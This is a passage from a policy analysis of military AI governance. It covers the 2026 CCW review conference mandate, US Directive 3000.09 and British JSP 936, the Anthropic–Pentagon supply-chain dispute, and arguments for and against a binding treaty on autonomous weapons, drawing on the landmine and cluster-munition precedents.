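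Most states wanted a new UN process, and many favoured a working group open to all members. China supported the idea. Russia rejected binding measures but did not object to a consensus-based dialogue, and proposed holding it in the UN Disarmament Commission. Just Security calls this proposal perhaps mischievous, because US objections had kept the commission from meeting formally in 2026. It also suggests that a consensus rule might persuade the United States and Russia to take part. Such a rule would give both countries the veto they already have in Geneva, so the new group might well produce the same kind of text as the talks there.

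A decision was harder to reach because the First Committee met in October, before the November review conference decided what would happen to the GGE. Now that the GGE will continue until the end of 2028, a second group would be most useful if it focused on the targeting software outside the GGE's mandate.

### From a principle to an American weapon

The United States applies its principles to autonomous weapons mainly through Pentagon Directive 3000.09. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and the revision made weapons that use AI subject to the 2020 ethical principles. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgement" comes from the directive, which does not require a person to approve each attack.

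The principle that people can stop a misbehaving system passes through four stages:

1. **Before development**, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the proposal.
2. **During testing**, the developers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It has to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for more input.
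3. **Before use**, senior officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.
4. **In the field**, operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Commanders must use the weapon in line with its testing, the training of its crew and the rules of engagement.

The loitering munition that followed a tank two kilometres beyond its search area would fail the second stage. The later update that added lorries to its target profile would probably need a new senior review, because the directive requires one when a weapon's targets change substantially. The United States therefore sets requirements for its own weapons that apparently no longer appear in the adopted Geneva text. American officials can presumably accept such rules as long as only they can change them.

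The review has wide exemptions. It does not cover supervised guns that defend ships and bases, or weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive it for urgent military need. Targeting software such as Maven appears to fall entirely outside it. The department doesn't publish a list of the weapons that have passed, although Congress has required annual reports on approvals and waivers. Rules of engagement are mostly secret, so outsiders can trace how the principle is carried out up to the review, but can rarely see how it is applied in an operation.

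Recent decisions have put pressure on this system without changing the directive's text. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half. His AI strategy of January 2026 argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It listed testing and certification as possible obstacles to speed and set up a team that could waive requirements not found in a statute, such as those in Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in late February 2026, when a contract with OpenAI cited it, but its requirement for rigorous testing gives less protection when there are fewer people to oversee that testing.

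### How Britain does it

Britain's Ministry of Defence published five AI principles in 2022, including human responsibility and understanding. In November 2024 it issued JSP 936, a set of instructions for all its AI projects. Under these instructions, each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, project teams must assess ethical risks, and the riskiest projects are referred to the ministry's most senior leaders.

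Unlike the American directive, the British instructions cover decision-support systems and office software as well as weapons. They are less exact than the directive about what a weapon must do when it cannot complete an attack as planned. Britain also says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but which weapons that rules out depends on how "fully" is defined.

China has endorsed one REAIM text and often calls for human control, but it has published nothing comparable to either set of rules, so foreign governments can compare little more than its principles with those of other countries.

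### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". These details come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion.

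In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave the company three days to accept it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule them out permanently. Officials replied that they had no plans for either prohibited use and that a supplier should not decide how the military operates.

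President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

The department relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in northern California found that the company's products did not pose a meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). But on 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under a 2018 procurement law.

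The rulings can coexist because they concern different legal powers. In practice, the department prevailed on the issue that mattered most to it. The appeals ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. The exclusion still stood as of mid-October 2026.

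The courts in both cases had to decide whether the government had acted within its powers when it penalised a supplier that insisted on limits, not whether human control is a good idea.

### Whether a contract can require human control

A contract has some advantages over a treaty. It takes effect when two parties sign, without needing consensus among 128 states, and one party can sue the other for breaking it. A supplier can also train its model to refuse certain tasks.

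The United States maintains that no treaty or customary rule requires human control as such. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, which a secretary can change without asking Congress. A contract that allows "any lawful use" therefore adds no duty of human control, even if both sides believe in such control.

OpenAI tried a compromise at the end of February 2026. Its published contract wording allows all lawful purposes but bars the department from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. According to OpenAI, the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen it. That is stronger than "any lawful use" alone, but the clause prohibits much less than Anthropic's ban did because the directive often allows a weapon to attack without a person's approval.

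Both companies have a problem enforcing their limits. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war if it thought the military had crossed its limits. Anthropic answered that it could not do this once Claude was running on classified systems. If that was right, the government had less to fear, but the ban was also weaker, because Anthropic could not see or stop a mission and had to trust the military to comply.

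Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have solved the problem of hurried approvals either, because it apparently allowed Claude to help find targets that an officer then approved. According to news reports, the military used Claude this way during the war with Iran, even after Trump's order.

The customer can also switch to another supplier, such as xAI, which makes Grok. A human control clause therefore has force only while the supplier is hard to replace or its competitors insist on similar terms. If all the leading developers insisted, they could make a large difference, though critics could fairly object that unelected executives were setting military policy. The clause would still give no rights to foreign governments or to people who are attacked, and an army could run an open-weight model without a contract.

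Contracts may work better for enforcing limits that the government itself wants. An army that writes error rates, audit logs and a stop function into its purchase terms has a commercial way to enforce its own principles. The A Coruña text encourages this by calling on states to include testing requirements in procurement.

### Whether the promises change what armies do

Sceptics can point out that governments have mostly promised what they were already doing. The Pentagon had a deactivation principle three years before it proposed one to other states. Britain had appointed officers for responsible AI before the A Coruña text encouraged states to do so. The promises were also easy to abandon. The Declaration calls for "rigorous testing", but it did not prevent the United States, its main sponsor, from halving its testing office, and the other endorsers had no procedure for objecting.

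*Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, by Pearson, describes military AI with limited human oversight as a test of multilateralism's credibility. The war with Iran began three weeks after the A Coruña summit. The United States had not endorsed the summit's text, so the war is weak evidence about the effect of endorsement. However, the United States had launched the Political Declaration and was using Maven at great speed.

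However, 50 of the 85 governments at A Coruña did not sign on the day, which would be odd if signing had no consequences. Officials seem to expect parliaments, allies and later negotiators to quote such texts back at them. Some governments may simply have wanted to avoid annoying the United States, so this is only indirect evidence that the wording itself matters.

The best evidence of changed policy comes from governments carrying out their own AI principles. Britain turned its 2022 principles into binding instructions for its staff within about two years. The Pentagon took three years to build its 2020 principles into Directive 3000.09, where reviewers can use them to reject a weapon. Both governments named officials and set procedures to carry out their principles. Examples of armies changing a rule because of the Political Declaration or a REAIM summit are much harder to find.

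Several countries that endorsed the Safe Schools Declaration, a voluntary 2015 pledge to protect education in war, have since changed their military manuals or doctrine to discourage soldiers from using schools. Outsiders would find it harder to check a commitment on military AI, because they cannot see whether an army's reviewers understand their software the way villagers can see soldiers living in a school.

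Voluntary texts could matter most in countries that are writing their first military AI policy, such as some of the African and Latin American endorsers. A small defence ministry will probably copy from an existing document, and the A Coruña text gives it a fairly good checklist. The text also suggests that states share information about their national policies, but only voluntarily and where security allows, and it does not ask them to publish anything. It encourages states to designate a national focal point for the responsible use of military AI, which outsiders could check more easily by asking each of the 45 endorsers to name theirs by the Nairobi summit in April 2027.

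## The dispute over a binding treaty

At the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the parties argued all week over whether an instrument on autonomous weapons should be binding, then postponed the decision. On 21 November 2026, they gave the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reports that the group is also to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

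Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said diplomacy could still deliver "concrete results". A diplomat from a country that wants new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

The previous mandate, from 2023, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The new one is for the instrument itself, which supports Thöni's point. But the 2023 mandate also included a preference for finishing before the end of 2025, according to a statement by the Netherlands. The group took until September 2026, so the end of 2028 may not be a firm deadline either.

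### From a protocol to an instrument

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal. They wanted the group to meet for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol the same year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold, who covers the talks in the newsletter Spoiler Alert, openly favours a treaty.

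On 23 October, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the committee responsible, proposed a slower timetable. Governments would negotiate for 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, ending with a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The two plans differ by only five working days, but the extra year matters more because it gives hesitant governments time to consult and opponents time to delay.

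The United States wanted a five-year path to a non-binding text. Britain, France and Germany looked for a middle position. In 2022 France and Germany had joined other European states in proposing a two-tier approach that would ban weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulate the rest. Britain has generally preferred guidance on good practice to a treaty. Russia argued that existing international humanitarian law already governs these weapons and that the group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

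China has said it could accept a binding ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it listed five features of these weapons, including complete autonomy throughout the mission and no way to stop the weapon once it starts. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that armies use today. India considers a binding instrument premature.

Early in the week a clear majority backed the Peruvian proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to it behind closed doors:

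1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. Some wanted "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol".
2. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Few people seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is itself a framework convention.
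3. That night the draft changed to a plain "protocol", then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to one without the presumption.
4. At about 2:00 the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

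Russia reportedly made the last objections, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. Løvold also blames the United States. That is fair for the week as a whole, since the US government openly preferred voluntary norms, but there is less evidence about its part in the final hours. The meetings were closed, so outsiders depend on what delegates chose to tell reporters.

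The most famous of these changes may be the least important, because "elaborate" is a normal verb for writing treaties. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention five years later. The treaty's supporters lost more when "protocol" became "instrument", because an instrument, unlike a protocol, need not be binding. Deleting "prohibitions and restrictions" also leaves the group free to produce a text that contains neither.

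### The quarrel over observers

The conference nearly didn't discuss the mandate. On the Thursday and Friday of the previous week, two annual meetings on the CCW's existing protocols ended without adopting their agendas. The meetings were meant to review what countries were doing about mines, booby traps and explosive remnants of war. Russia had refused to agree to the agendas unless observers spoke only in a single segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", according to Løvold (2026) in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. If any one state complained that an observer had broken this condition, the segment would have to stop.

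The demand covered campaign groups and other observers, but its main target was the EU, which has been an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia called this an abuse of observer status. Ireland, speaking as holder of the EU Council presidency, replied that the conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected to the conditions, so the American and Russian delegations did not act as a bloc.

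Russia has a small point, because speeches about Ukraine take time from a meeting about booby traps. But its condition would have let any party that disliked one sentence from the EU silence every observer, including the ICRC.

On 16 November Russia blocked the review conference's agenda too, and the organisers had to cancel some formal meetings. Much of the work then moved into closed sessions. The dispute therefore made the talks themselves less accountable, because citizens of the 128 parties have no official record of who deleted which words. The annual meeting of November 2025 had also been disrupted; Reaching Critical Will recorded that it lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

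### What consensus does to a text

A simple calculation with an invented figure shows how hard it is for any sentence to pass. If each of *n* parties independently has a chance *p* of objecting to it, the sentence survives with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each of 128 parties independently had a 2% chance of objecting to a sentence, the chance that none would object would be about 8%. Real objections are not independent, since the same few governments object to many sentences. But the calculation helps explain why drafters choose words that nobody dislikes enough to block, such as "instrument".

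Consensus gives every party the same veto, but the veto is most useful to governments that would be content with no agreement. If the conference had failed in November, the GGE's mandate would have run out. Russia would have lost little, while the treaty's supporters would have lost the only permanent forum on the subject. So the supporters made concessions, most of them in the last few hours. Stop Killer Robots had called a mandate without a specified outcome "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject", but no state rejected it.

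Supporters of strong rules have used the veto before. In 2011 the United States and other large military powers backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states refused, and the protocol failed. They had little to lose because most of them already had a much stronger treaty outside the CCW. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have no such fallback, which weakens their position in negotiations.

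Defenders of consensus argue that rules on weapons are of little use without the countries that own the weapons. Their best example is the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which China, Russia and the United States have all joined. However, no army depended on blinding lasers at the time, and the CCW's parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible".

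### How many states want a treaty

Campaigners, journalists and diplomats cite at least four figures for support. They measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | States ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft elements | Early September 2026 |
| 98 | States that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one | Middle of the review conference |
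| 130 | States that campaigners list as supporting a binding instrument | October and November 2026 |
| 163 | Votes for a First Committee resolution on negotiating "an instrument" | 29 October 2026 |

The lowest figure started with the 42 countries for which Brazil read out a joint statement in September 2025, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). It rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March 2026, when a group of African states joined, according to Varella in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. When a whole group joins at once, the total is a poor guide to how hard each member would defend the text in negotiations.

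Sixty-six of these states are CCW parties, just over half of the 128, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Before the group cut down the rolling text in September, these states had said they were ready to negotiate on it. Some might not consider the adopted version a sufficient basis for negotiations. The 42-state statement also referred to "an instrument" without saying that it should be binding.

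The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The title slightly overstates the support, since the count, according to Jurist, includes states that are only "open to" negotiating. Reuters put the number at around 100. Delegates from more than 120 countries attended the opening, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026), so 98 was a large majority of the countries present.

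*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign's longer list has 130 supporting countries and only about a dozen opponents. The CCW has only 128 parties, so some supporters must be outside it and have no say in Geneva.

The vote of 163 is the easiest to misuse as evidence of support for a binding treaty. It includes countries outside the CCW, and the resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", which a government that wants only voluntary guidelines could consistently support. The table shows the committee votes on autonomous weapons since the first resolution.

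| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support has barely changed, although the 2026 text asked for much more than the 2023 one, which mainly requested a report. More importantly, the United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the next two. Support can rise or fall when the full Assembly votes, usually in December. It fell to 152 in 2023 and rose to 164 in 2025.

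Polls are weaker evidence than any of these. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. Few people would say they oppose controlling such weapons, and the result doesn't show what respondents would give up for a treaty.

### The argument for a treaty

The supporters' case has four premises and a conclusion:

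1. Existing law does not specify how much control people must keep over a weapon.
2. Governments therefore read the law differently, and some readings allow weapons that others forbid.
3. Voluntary pledges cannot settle the difference, because a government can drop them when they become inconvenient.
4. A treaty would bind the states that join it and create a stigma that restrains some of those that don't.
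5. So states should negotiate a treaty.

#### Whether existing law is enough

Russia's main objection to a binding treaty is that international humanitarian law already covers every weapon. On this view, an attack that kills civilians indiscriminately is unlawful whether a person or a program chose the target, so a treaty would either repeat existing law or add restrictions that its supporters have not justified.

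Supporters of a treaty can answer that IHL already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, yet states, including Russia, still accepted a specific ban on blinding lasers. A specific rule settles in advance some cases that a general rule leaves to each commander. For example, a rule on how long and over what area a weapon may search would directly reduce the user's uncertainty about what it will strike, the concern behind the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

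The September talks also support the first premise. Delegates could not agree whether IHL requires an attacker to anticipate a weapon's effects, and they dropped the clause. If experienced government lawyers disagree about that, the existing law is not specific enough to guide a captain with a drone. But no treaty will help much against a government that already ignores the law, such as one whose army shells apartment blocks on purpose.

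#### Whether definitions would age

Practical problems arise when countries interpret the law differently. Suppose two allies share a stock of loitering munitions, and one believes the law requires that an operator be able to abort an attack while the other doesn't. They need two sets of procedures for the same weapon, and a manufacturer has little reason to build in the abort link unless its strictest customer pays for it. A common definition and rule would remove these problems.

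Critics reply that new technology would soon make any definition obsolete. The GGE needed three years to agree on its definition, while an army can change a drone's behaviour overnight with a software update. They argue that a treaty listing today's systems would fail to cover the next generation or, worse, give states an official excuse to use it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can ban weapons it does not list. It covers any toxic chemical unless the chemical is meant for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. The Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018 was not on the convention's lists at the time, but the ban still applied. Drafters could similarly define autonomous weapons by what they do rather than how they work, as the definition from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) already does.

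The objection remains stronger for detailed limits than for definitions. If a protocol set a maximum flight time or a required error rate, that number might be outdated in ten years, and the CCW's parties would again need consensus to change it. A wiser design would put the main duties in the treaty and the numbers in an annex that a majority can amend, though the governments that insist on consensus would probably reject it.

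#### Whether anyone could verify it

Few people dispute that political commitments are easy to drop, as the United States showed when it suspended its work on the Political Declaration. A treaty is harder to leave because withdrawal usually requires formal notice, a waiting period and, in many countries, a vote in parliament.

A binding duty may be no better kept than a pledge if nobody can check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot see from the outside whether a drone waits for an operator's approval. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest germ warfare programme in history after joining it.

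Supporters of a treaty can point out that most of the law of war has no inspectors. The ban on blinding lasers has none, yet armies do not appear to have used such lasers on a large scale. Investigators can also learn something after an attack, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could require armies to keep mission logs, so that a state accused of a violation would have to produce the logs or explain why it couldn't.

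The reply works fairly well for limits on use, because violations leave victims and debris, but badly for limits on what an army keeps ready. Suppose a state has 10,000 drones that need human approval to strike, and software that can remove that requirement. It could comply with the treaty for years and abandon it on the first night of a war. Its neighbour would know this and prepare the same software. A treaty could still restrain exports, police use and use in smaller wars where neither side fears for its survival, but it would be least reliable in the wars that most worry governments.

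The fourth premise, that stigma restrains states outside a treaty, is harder to judge by reasoning alone. Two earlier treaties give some evidence.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

Both treaties began after the CCW disappointed their supporters. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the rules on mines without banning them. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Governments negotiated the final text in Oslo in less than three weeks, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when it did not get them. China, India and Russia also stayed out.

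Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions in 2007, a few months after a CCW review conference had failed to agree on negotiations. These weapons scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, many of which do not explode on landing but kill people later. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru were in the small group that led that process, and they all proposed mandates for a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2026.

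After the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions were agreed, several countries that had not joined them changed their behaviour. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the number of countries producing them fell from more than 50 to about a dozen. In 2014 the United States, which had not joined the mine treaty, gave up using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016 after orders fell and investors became uncomfortable. Norway's *1C*, a statement to the First Committee, says that annual UN votes show support for such treaties "well beyond formal States Parties".

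This is decent evidence that stigma can work, but not all of these changes came from the treaties. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty banned them. The changes were also reversible. American policy on mines has shifted with each new president since 2017, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine.

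Stigma is a weaker constraint on autonomous weapons than on anti-personnel mines. By the 1990s many generals thought they could manage without mines, but few would now say the same of software that lets a drone finish its attack after the enemy has jammed its radio. However, the companies that make the chips, models and cameras used in autonomous weapons sell mainly to civilians, and they may care more about their reputation than shell manufacturers do.

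### The European withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Lithuania had left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty, and they argued that they could not give up a useful defensive weapon while their likely attacker kept it. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its participation in the landmine treaty, although under the treaty a withdrawal cannot take effect while the withdrawing country is at war.

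These departures weaken the argument from stigma. The five countries were stable democracies with good records of compliance, the kind of state that should feel the stigma most, yet they left once they felt threatened enough. Governments that feel similarly threatened might never join a treaty on autonomous weapons, or might join and then leave when war seems near.

The withdrawals also show that a treaty is harder to leave than a pledge. Each government had to make its case in public, win a vote in parliament and wait six months, which gave neighbours and campaigners time to object. The United States did not have to do any of this to set aside its own political declaration. About 160 states remain in the landmine treaty.

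The comparison with mines may overstate how much a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict states. The landmine treaty bans a whole category of weapon, whereas the ICRC's proposal would still let Poland use autonomous munitions against tanks, within limits on time and area, but not against infantry. A country that expects an armoured invasion would give up much less under that proposal, though Ukraine's experience suggests that small groups of soldiers on foot now matter as much as tanks.

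### Whether to leave the CCW

States that want binding rules have three main routes.

| Route | Who can stop it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new CCW protocol | Any of the 128 parties | Blinding lasers, 1995 |
| A treaty through the General Assembly | Enough votes to deny it a majority | Arms trade, 2013 |
| A separate conference | Only states that take part | Landmines, 1997; cluster munitions, 2008 |

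Adopting a treaty by vote in the UN General Assembly gets less attention than it deserves. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Within days the treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China abstained, then joined the treaty in 2020. The 130 countries on the campaign's list would be enough for a two-thirds majority in favour of a treaty on autonomous weapons, even if every UN member voted. But they probably would not all vote for a text that contained real limits.

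Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, wants Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Some former military officials also told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. The main advantage of such a process is that negotiators could keep the clauses that a few governments removed in Geneva, such as those on traceability and on updates that change a weapon's targets.

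States that want a binding treaty would probably have to negotiate it without the United States, Russia and Israel, and perhaps without China and India. Those countries build or use many of the weapons in question. The treaty would not bind them unless they joined, and they could dismiss it as a project of states with little to give up. It could also divide NATO. The cluster munition treaty lets its members fight alongside states that have not joined, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would need a similar clause to cover, for example, a Norwegian officer working in a headquarters that uses American software. If the clause were too broad, members could leave the forbidden part of an operation to an ally.

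The new mandate makes an immediate exit from the Geneva talks less likely, because hesitant governments can now reply that the GGE should have its two years. But supporters of a treaty could keep working in Geneva until the end of 2028 while drafting a treaty elsewhere and collecting promises to sign it. This would take some diplomats' time and annoy a few governments. It would also give Russia and the United States a reason to compromise that they lacked in November, since blocking a protocol would no longer prevent a treaty.
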